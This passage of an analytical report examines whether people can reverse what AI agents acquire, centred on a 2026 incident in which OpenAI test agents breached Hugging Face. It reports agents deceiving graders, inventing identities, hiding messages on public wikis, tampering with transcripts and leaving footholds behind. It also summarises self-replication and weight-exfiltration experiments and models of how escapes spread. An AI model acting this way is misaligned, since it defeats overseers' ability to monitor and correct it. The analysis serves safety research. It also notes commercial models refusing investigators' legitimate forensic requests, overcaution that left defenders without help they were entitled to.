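This weakens the hope that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable incident, will always come before a catastrophe. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote after the Hugging Face report that she was not sure there would be another one "before it’s too late". She expected capabilities to advance extremely fast over the following six months. Her concern goes beyond detection, but more capable agents would also tend to make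 fewer of the mistakes that exposed these ones. Several of the 2026 signals were accidents, such as the overloaded Artifactory server.

### Did the agents try to hide?

Sceptics can reply that the best-studied case shows little of the concealment that would make this bias dangerous. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated systems that graded their work. METR reached a similar conclusion. The agents also said very openly that they intended to cheat in their chains of thought, which OpenAI's staff could read. But an agent planning to keep its power for years would have had more reason to hide its intentions.

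This is evidence that careless acquisitions are visible. But the agents did try to deceive the automated scorer and get past automated security checks, because they thought these could keep them from passing. No human reviewer was in their way. In AISI's case, a human maintainer had to approve the agent's code, and the agent invented identities to win approval and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent with a short horizon may therefore be open with people only as long as they don't obstruct its task.

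If that is right, using monitors to block agents' actions gives agents a reason to evade them. A monitor that only records what agents do gives them less reason to hide, at least if they don't expect the record to affect their score. But it stops nothing until a person or another system responds. Companies that want both openness and protection may need both monitors that agents can't easily tamper with and monitors that intervene.

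Some of the agents' records are also not fully trustworthy. METR found small alterations in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The alterations it noticed were all obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI maintains none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, or they may disagree about what counts as affecting a log.

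The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for concealment, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, also had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he expects to have one in future investigations.

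### Would ordinary safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI's other reply is that the agents were running without the protections it gives to customers. Two of those are directly relevant to whether anyone would notice. OpenAI had switched off the first, its hacking filters, for the test. The second is "auto-review", an optional mode in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. When an agent proposes an action that needs extra permissions, a second model first reviews the action and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

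OpenAI tested both the filters and auto-review after the incident. The filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments on a set of the runs involved in the attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Even a reviewer that catches only half of an agent's dangerous actions has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of the first five, if its mistakes are independent. Because auto-review checks each action before the agent carries it out, it can also stop a single harmful act, which monitoring after the fact cannot do.

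The claim is credible, and it means customers' agents are much less likely to repeat the July attack. But OpenAI ran these tests on an attack it had already studied, by agents that had never had to get past the reviewer. An agent that went through auto-review on every run might learn which requests get approved. The filters are also less relevant to an agent like the one at the Medicare portal, because its task was to look up a statistic, which would not have looked like hacking until the agent started to hack.

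The protections were also missing where a developer runs its newest and least understood models. Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try hard to find holes in those environments.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing. It believes that if the new system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This too is a judgment made in hindsight, and an alert does not guarantee that anyone will stop the agents, as the events of 27 June showed. So OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the agents were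 using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems, so under the new rule they would probably have had to stop the test.

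## Can what agents take be taken back?

People can end an agent's process in seconds, but that does not undo what the agent has done. A password it copied still works, an account it created stays open until somebody closes it, and a file it published can't be made private again. The sceptics' third premise, that people can reverse what they can see, therefore depends on what the agent took.

### Ranking acquisitions by how hard they are to undo

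The costs below are rough, and each row assumes that people know about the acquisition.

| What an agent takes or changes | How people undo it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| A running process | End it | Seconds |
| A credential | Cancel it and issue a new one | Minutes or hours, plus repairs to any program that relied on the old one |
| Administrator access | Remove new accounts, replace every secret the agent could read, rebuild the machines | Days or weeks of work, with systems offline |
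| Money | Recall the payment, or sue | Little if the victim acts quickly, otherwise up to the whole sum |
| A change to software that others rely on | Withdraw it and get every user to replace it | Grows with the number of users |
| Influence on the training of later models | Go back to an earlier version of the model and train again | Weeks or months of computing time |
| Private data made public | Delete the public copy | Very little, but other people's copies remain |

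Administrator access is much harder to undo than a single stolen password because an administrator can open accounts, read stored passwords and alter the records that would show what happened. Agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's systems on 19 July, leaving staff with up to 956 to replace.

Nobody has reported an agent taking money in the 2026 cases, so the row on money is based on experience with human thieves. A bank can often recall a payment if it hears about the theft the same day. Once the thief has moved the money through several accounts, the victim may get little of it back.

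A change to shared software is harder to undo because the people who withdraw it don't control the machines it has reached. Agents attempted such changes at both companies. From 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted program in Artifactory with its own version, so machines requesting the original could have run the agent's code instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. On 13 July, agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached the live service. Hugging Face also checked its published software packages and found them clean. In both cases, staff could remove the change in one place, but if ten thousand customers had installed it, each of them would have had to act too.

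An acquisition that is easy to undo can still do great harm. Stopping a process that is shutting down a hospital's computers takes seconds, but a patient may already have died because of the shutdown.

### The clean-up of July 2026

The best evidence that people can reverse a large acquisition comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of programs agents had started. They reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had controlled and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

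Deleting things one by one would probably not have been enough. Suppose agents leave behind 339 items, the number OpenAI removed, disabled or shut down that night. If responders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all is 0.99³³⁹, or about 3%. Even at 99.9% for each item, it is only about 71%. Some missed items, such as a message folder, do little harm, but a missed administrator account can undo the rest of the work. Rebuilding a machine from clean copies avoids this problem because it discards everything on the machine, including anything responders missed.

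Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure this way, according to an article by Rob T. Lee for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the company's machines, and staff could not tell it apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company also replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace theirs.

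Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

By 23 July OpenAI had also shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and of other models derived from it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

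OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the incident and partly because its next model, Astra, was so capable. It also moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays" to its research.

Recovery was also easier because both companies controlled the machines they had to rebuild, and because only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, so shutting it down cut off no customers. The evidence that OpenAI's clean-up worked comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. METR's investigation did not cover the clean-up.

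### What earlier agents left behind

OpenAI had already cleaned up once, on 5 and 6 July, but by 13 July agents had administrator access to the rebuilt Artifactory. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left there. Anyone who could reach the service could read it without logging in. The new agents used it to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster.

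The new agents' model came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI had given it different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The new agents did not need to share the earlier agents' aims or repeat most of their work. The earlier agents had left their access behind, like the agent in the worked example that had no reason to give back its second cluster, and the new agents picked it up six days later.

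Unlike a stolen password, the leftovers let the agents create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so cancelling one credential would not have kept them out. OpenAI notes that the agents therefore did not have to keep a program running inside the system to preserve their access. A stored file was enough, so responders looking only for suspicious activity could have found nothing between the two runs.

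An agent that cares only about the next hour can therefore leave behind something that works until somebody removes it. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year, although their runs would last days at most. The tokens gave limited access, and the agents' later attempts to turn it into administrator access failed.

Human intruders could also use such leftovers. On 19 July, presumably for their own convenience, the agents changed OpenAI's network in a way that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the public internet.

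Sceptics can point out that the 19 July agents were taking a hacking test, so they were looking for this kind of material and knew how to use it. An agent that answers customers' questions would be less likely to recognise it. The agents' activity that day also set off the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack. An inherited foothold may stay hidden while unused, but using it gives someone a new chance to notice it.

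### Behaviour that survived the rebuild

Some of the earlier agents' influence may have survived in the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during a period when agents had access to the unsanctioned message board and a route to the internet. The rebuild of Artifactory in early July wiped the board but could not remove anything the model had learned from using such a board. Less than three days after the new service came online, agents had set up another board that worked differently.

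The July agents might have thought of a message board anyway, since agents in May invented the first one without any such experience. But in other cases, such as the task on the mock social media site, training clearly rewarded the wrong behaviour. In another case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the test to copy the original into its answer, and was rewarded.

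To undo this kind of influence, a company can return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before the problem began, then repair the faulty tasks and train again. This works only if the company knows when the problem began and which other models have inherited it. Developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs (distillation), so bad behavior could spread to models that never encountered the faulty task. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of internal models whose outputs it uses to train others.

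Even finding every copy took OpenAI some time. On 29 July, six days after reporting that it had shut down the model family, it shut down one more checkpoint, a little-used one it had since identified. The company at least had access to that checkpoint, which it would not have to a copy on somebody else's machines.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

People may be unable to take back what an AI agent has acquired. They may also be able to in principle but find it too disruptive, because they would have to shut down a system they depend on. Or they may never try because they don't know the agent has acquired anything.

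#### Impossible to undo

The private data that left Hugging Face meets this definition. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file contained material for CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. The agents also encrypted a smaller CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

Hugging Face can delete the public copies on its own site, but outsiders had already copied some of the stolen material. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories in which agents left files for later collection. A security company's automatic monitoring listed 544 items there and retrieved 510 of them, including largely intact stolen files, and nobody can be sure who else made copies. The uploads the company recorded covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days.

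The damage seems to have been limited. By Hugging Face's own account, quoted by Schneier on Security, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with the hacking test, though Lee reported that the company had earlier said the agents took no user data.

Stolen passwords become useless once their owners replace them, but an intruder can study stolen source code for weaknesses for as long as the company uses it, and a test becomes a poorer measure of ability if its solutions circulate. This loss is permanent but small compared with what would have happened if the agents had put medical records in the same repositories.

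#### Too costly to undo

No incident so far clearly meets this definition. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and removed it from the agents' test environment after the second clean-up. Hugging Face had the resources to rebuild a third of its infrastructure.

The closest case may be GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. OpenAI withdrew the research model but kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to the public. It had a good reason, because customers' agents run with safeguards that the test agents lacked. But withdrawing a model with many customers would also have been far more disruptive than withdrawing one used by a few researchers. We can't tell from the incident whether OpenAI would have accepted that disruption if it had trusted its safeguards less.

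A company may also decide that reversal costs too much even when it could easily afford it. Suppose that rebuilding a system would cost a company $30 million in lost business, and that there is a 5% chance agents have left a foothold that would later do $200 million of damage to the company and $1 billion of damage to other people. The company's own expected loss is $10 million, so it saves money by leaving the system alone. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $60 million, which is twice the cost of the rebuild.

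The more people depend on a system, the more disruption shutting it down causes, but the damage an agent could do through hidden access to it probably grows too. Dependence therefore makes people less likely to take back control mainly when the harm from an interruption is certain and immediate, while the danger from the agent is uncertain or falls on somebody else.

#### Never undone because nobody knows

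No known incident can fully meet this definition, because somebody had to discover it, but several came close. One of the three break-ins by Anthropic's models went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a largely abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, which included tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

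Independent researchers discovered the wiki's role and published their findings in early September. Within hours there were hints that many other wikis might be involved (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). Volunteers were still finding new sites the following week (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). There are probably other sites that nobody has found yet.

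Forgotten access could be more dangerous than old messages on a wiki. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, agents used other people's exposed credentials to set up small programs on Hugging Face that relayed the agents' internet traffic. OpenAI described these programs in its August report and found no evidence linking them to the later attack. But they show that agents can set up infrastructure on another company's service well before anyone investigates.

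Making credentials expire can help even when nobody has noticed that an agent has them. If every credential expires after a day, a forgotten copy soon stops working. The tokens that agents obtained on 9 July could have remained valid until July 2027 if OpenAI had not cut off the service. Regularly reinstalling machines has a similar effect on programs that agents leave running. Neither measure can retrieve data that has been published. Expiring credentials also won't keep out an agent that can make new ones, unless the company regularly replaces whatever the agent uses to make them.

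## Could an agent that copies itself out be beyond recall?

OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but they depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. METR found that activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI said the programs that agents had left on Hugging Face's machines mostly fetched commands from agents still running at OpenAI. A model that copied its own weights to an outside machine and ran there would not depend on its developer, which could no longer retrain it or switch it off. Researchers call this self-exfiltration. It is the strongest candidate for a single irreversible step that an agent might take without a long-term plan.

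### What an escape would require

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. They found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. An escape would matter only if the copy also did something consequential afterwards.

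| What must hold | How an agent with a short horizon might manage it | What usually prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Its task involves servers that store them, or it uses a public model instead | Developers keep commercial models' weights out of agents' reach |
| Somewhere to run | It takes a second machine to finish its task faster | Large models need costly processors and a lot of storage |
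| A way to keep paying or stealing | Someone else's account covers the cost and nobody checks the bill | Owners want their machines back |
| Escape from removal | The copy is on a machine that nobody inspects | Once people start looking, the copy has to keep moving |
| A further use for its freedom | Its instructions have no end point | When the task is over, it has nothing left to do |

An agent can come across a file of weights or a spare machine without planning ahead. With luck, a copy might also stay hidden and have its costs covered for a few weeks. Surviving for years is harder, because the copy would have to find new machines before it lost the old ones, and an agent that pursues only its current task has no reason to do that.

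An agent's access to model weights depends mostly on where it works. A customer's agent exchanges text with a commercial model on the developer's servers, without access to the weights. An agent that maintains or trains models may be able to read and change them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train or replace anything, the agent retrained the model behind the application and replaced the old version with the new one. The same model powered future instances of the agent. The agent did not escape, but the experiments show that an agent may change its successor's weights simply because that seems useful for the job.

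Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been tightening access to its models' weights. This makes it harder for a model to copy itself, but an agent could still install a public model on an outside machine and give that model its instructions. The result would be a less capable agent that its original developer could not switch off either.

### Copying on instruction

Researchers at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two AI systems using freely downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba had copied themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to 32 models, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each system to replicate itself in a separate computing environment and gave it the login details. A trial succeeded only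 if the copy was running independently and could answer a message.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best succeeded in 70% of trials, and one model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded in 30%. The systems had to find and install missing software and work out how to start the model, but they did not have to break into anything.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested self-replication that also required hacking. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to hack a second machine, copy a model onto it along with the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy responded to requests.

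| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 |
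| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

The rates depend on how we count refusals. If we count them as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%, while Opus 4.6's falls only to about 72%. Refusals were also an unreliable safeguard. The Qwen models often refused because the task involved unauthorised access, but sometimes complied when the researchers presented the same task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

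Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could install another company's model on a hacked machine. To copy itself, it would first have had to get its weights out of Anthropic.

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from Anthropic's release of Opus 4 in May 2025 to its release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The models got better at setting up a large model on an unfamiliar computer, which is ordinary work that developers want their agents to do well. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually moved them but rarely got the copy to respond. Hacking ability explains almost none of the rise, because all three Opus models took full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they did not refuse.

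#### Easy targets

The experiment gave the agents many advantages. Each target had one easy, planted weakness and no defences, and its application stored the login details the agents needed to take over the machine. The researchers named the target in the instructions and made sure it had suitable processors. Air and colleagues think an agent outside the laboratory would struggle most to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

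In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring, and says that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be conspicuous.

The Hugging Face attack, two months later, weakened the first part of this objection, because OpenAI's agents got into a real company that had not planted any weaknesses for them. File size remains an obstacle, since the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 160 times as much as the 731-megabyte private file that the agents downloaded in July. But large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable machines.

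#### A chain of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single set of instructions. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there, passed on the instructions and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next one reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, although the researchers had prepared each target in advance. They stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

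Each of these agents only had to take over the next machine and pass on its instructions, without planning how to reach India, so the chain could continue beyond any one agent's planning horizon. If a task is open-ended enough, a series of agents that each plan only a short way ahead can keep pursuing it, much as OpenAI's agents used the message board to continue one another's projects. An escape could therefore spread without any agent aiming to spread for years. It could start with badly written instructions, though few ordinary tasks would call for copies on other people's machines.

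### Has an agent ever escaped on its own?

No AI agent is publicly confirmed to have copied its weights out of its developer's control on its own initiative. In May 2026, O'Reilly knew of nobody who had even used a language model to spread copies of itself outside a laboratory. OpenAI describes agents taking credentials, source code and private data from Hugging Face, but does not describe them copying model weights. That omission does not establish that none of them tried, and nobody would have a record of a copy that escaped unnoticed.

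Models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues, but AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. An agent trained to finish long tasks may still have more reason to copy itself than one trained on short tasks, because losing its machine halfway through would mean failing.

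Models have tried to copy themselves in situations that researchers designed to tempt them. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. It seems to have been trying to protect its values from future training, so the experiment is better evidence about planned escape than about unplanned escape.

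A trial at Fudan is closer to unplanned acquisition. Pan and colleagues told a system to read an update file and keep itself and its ongoing processes running during the upgrade. According to the file, the old version would be shut down permanently because it might replicate itself. This may have suggested the idea, but nobody told the system to replicate, and it copied itself onto another machine. It was following its instructions quite literally, since "persistent operation" is hard to reconcile with permanent shutdown. The result comes from a single constructed scenario, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

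Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and others, in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. The researchers had given the models access to a cluster of machines, so the models did not need to escape from anything. But such pressure gives an agent a short-term reason to make copies, for example to handle more work before a deadline. If the agent did not shut the copies down afterwards, they would keep running, like any other forgotten program, until someone else did.

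### Would one escape become many?

Whether people could remove an escaped model depends partly on how fast it spreads. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. One escaped copy leads on average to R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

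At R = 0.9, one escape produces about 10 copies in all and then dies out.

If R is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow, but the first few may still disappear before they can spread. Let q be the chance that all the descendants of one copy eventually die out, along with the copy itself. This happens only if every new copy it makes also fails to establish a lasting line. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, then

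q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At R = 1.5, the solution is q ≈ 0.42, so a single escape has about a 58% chance of persisting.

| R | Average total copies from one escape | Chance that one escape persists | Chance that at least one of ten escapes persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | No limit in the model | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | No limit in the model | 58% | Over 99.9% |
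| 2 | No limit in the model | 80% | Over 99.9% |

Small changes in defence matter a great deal when R is near 1. If defenders can cut R from 1.1 to 0.9, even ten escapes will die out after about a hundred copies in total. If R stays above 1, one failed escape is little reassurance, because the next may succeed.

Nobody knows what R would be for a real model. In the Palisade experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies took to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant's 2024 report. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts, and R would be above 1 if more than one in 240 succeeded. If defenders removed each copy after 10 hours, more than one attempt in 10 would have to succeed.

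This calculation probably overstates how easily copies would spread. Finding a suitable machine could take much longer than an hour, and the owner of an expensive processor may quickly notice that someone else is using it. R would also fall as copies used up the vulnerable machines and defenders repaired the rest. The model assumes that each copy survives or fails independently, but one software update could shut out thousands at once. On the other hand, R doesn't account for a copy that never spreads and that nobody ever finds.

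#### The Morris worm

A program has already spread much further than its author seems to have intended. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but administrators could have faked the result to keep it out, so Morris made it ignore the result one time in seven. That was often enough to fill computers with copies and slow them to a halt. Within a day the worm had reached thousands of machines, or about a tenth of the internet.

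People cleaned up the worm within days. Programmers at several universities analysed its code and worked out how to block it, and administrators repaired and restarted their machines. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to receive the instructions for blocking the worm. The US government soon funded a centre to coordinate responses to future incidents.

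The worm had no goals and could not plan, so large-scale spread does not require foresight. But the mistake that made it spread so aggressively also made it obvious. Every copy was the same program, so anyone who understood one could stop the others. Copies of a language model may be harder to recognise. In the Palisade experiment, agents moved the files in several ways and set up each new machine differently.

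A language model is harder to spread than the Morris worm in other respects. The worm was tiny and could run on common computers of its day, whereas even the smaller Qwen models in this experiment needed a specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The internet of 1988 also had almost no organised defence. The worm shows that an accidental spread can be both very large and reversible, but these differences make it a poor guide to how far a model is likely to spread.

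### Hunted, poor and out of date

Sceptics can argue that an escaped copy would struggle to keep running. Its developer, the police and the owners of its machines would all want to remove it. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for the smaller Qwen models at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $9,000–18,000 a year for a copy. The larger Qwen model would cost about $44,000–70,000 a year. The most capable commercial models may need much more hardware. A copy could steal computing power instead of renting it, but each theft would give someone another reason to look for it.

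An escaped copy would also fall behind newer models. In the Palisade experiment, one model rarely succeeded in May 2025, but its successor usually succeeded by the following February. People hunting an escaped copy could use its successors and run them on far more hardware. The copy could try to keep up by switching to newer public models. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and run on a single processor, already matched GPT-5.4's success rate in the same experiment. An agent with only a short-term task might not object to being replaced this way, but it would have no reason to arrange it unless that helped with the task.

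People who worry about this can reply that an outdated copy could still do harm. Hospitals and small companies often run old software, so a model that can no longer break into a well-defended bank may still be able to break into their systems. The copy's developer could not correct its behaviour, limit what it does, or withdraw it if someone discovered a dangerous flaw. In *Futurism*'s article, Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI that can copy itself to thousands of computers.

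Every model whose weights are public is already beyond recall. Alibaba cannot withdraw the copies of Qwen that people have downloaded, and criminals can undo its safety training by training it further. An escaped copy of such a model would be one more source of harm alongside the many people who can already misuse it.

The escape of a model more capable than any public one would be much more serious. Anyone who found the weights could copy them, remove the safeguards and use the model. The developer would have lost control of the weights as well as the agent, and could not regain it by deleting the original copy. This danger would shrink as public models caught up, although the damage might be done by then. An agent could cause this loss without seeking power, for example by moving its weights to an exposed machine to finish a job faster, even if it stopped running soon afterwards.

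An escaped agent would need something harmful to do before it could itself cause a catastrophe. According to a September 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a system's objectives, persistence, autonomy and access to tools matter far more to the danger than its ability to copy itself. A short-horizon agent without an open-ended task has little reason to use its freedom for long, so a catastrophe caused by the agent itself seems much less likely than a harmless or short-lived escape. I would worry more about people getting hold of the model's weights.

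### What could people do about it?

A copy on a few known machines is a familiar security problem. People can disconnect the machines, cut the power to a data centre if necessary, and rebuild from clean software. The hard part is finding every copy, and people's options get much worse if they miss any.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case for the research organisation RAND. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He leaves out local measures and examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice:

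- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would produce electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside, while power grids could suffer badly. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
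- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating. But the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and even a partial one would disrupt services that people depend on.
- **Sending specialised AI after it.** This would be more targeted, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of the hunter too.

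Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so prevention and advance planning matter most. He imagines an AI that can survive without human maintainers and has goals that threaten people on a large scale, which is far more than a stray copy left behind by a coding agent. But his analysis shows why the fourth rung on the earlier scale of severity, copies on so many machines that nobody can find them all, is so close to the top, since by then the remedies could themselves cause a disaster.

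*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly recommends investing early in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack if regaining control were impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, which would help prevent an escape.

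Even recognising the problem could take time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who or what was responsible before they could settle on an international response. The July attack shows how hard this can be, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as the intruders.

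Some developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but it downgraded this in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, so that ability no longer holds up a model's release.

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened outside structured testing. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that copied itself out during a test, and the developer's off switch would not reach the copy.

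## Do many small acquisitions add up?

The sceptics' fourth premise is that separate agents do not pool what they take. The number of agents could still matter in three ways. More runs make it more likely that one of them does something rare and severe, even if no agents cooperate. Agents may pool their access after all. And many small losses may weaken a society's ability to respond to trouble, although nobody gains the power that people have lost.

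### One bad run among millions

Suppose each run has the same small chance, p, of an irreversible act, such as publishing a hospital's patient records, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such act in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

| Chance per run | At least one in 10 million runs | At least one in 520 million runs (10 million a week for a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
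| 1 in 10 million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 41% |

Ten million agent runs is not many at current levels of use. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex had 5 million weekly users in early June, about half of whom kept more than one task going at once. If each user starts two tasks a week, Codex alone reaches ten million runs weekly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

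Irreversible acts aren't necessarily catastrophic, and most would probably be small. The same formula applies to catastrophic acts, but with a lower p.

### Why nobody knows the rate

The dispute is over p, which nobody has measured for irreversible acts. Lesser misconduct is common enough to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and that severe cases of evading monitors were about as common.

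Counting occurrences in tests doesn't work for very rare acts. If testers see none in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Seeing none in 8,600 sessions would put the rate below about one in 2,900. Putting the rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs with no such act.

Ordinary use gives sceptics better evidence. If people have run agents 500 million times without a catastrophe that nobody could have missed, the rate for those agents is probably below one in 170 million. But that bound still allows as many as three catastrophes in the next 500 million runs, and it doesn't cover agents that are more capable or have wider permissions.

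*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. The method uses the fact that p varies from one situation to another. For each prompt in a small sample, the researchers measure the probability that the model misbehaves, even if it usually behaves well. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger sample.

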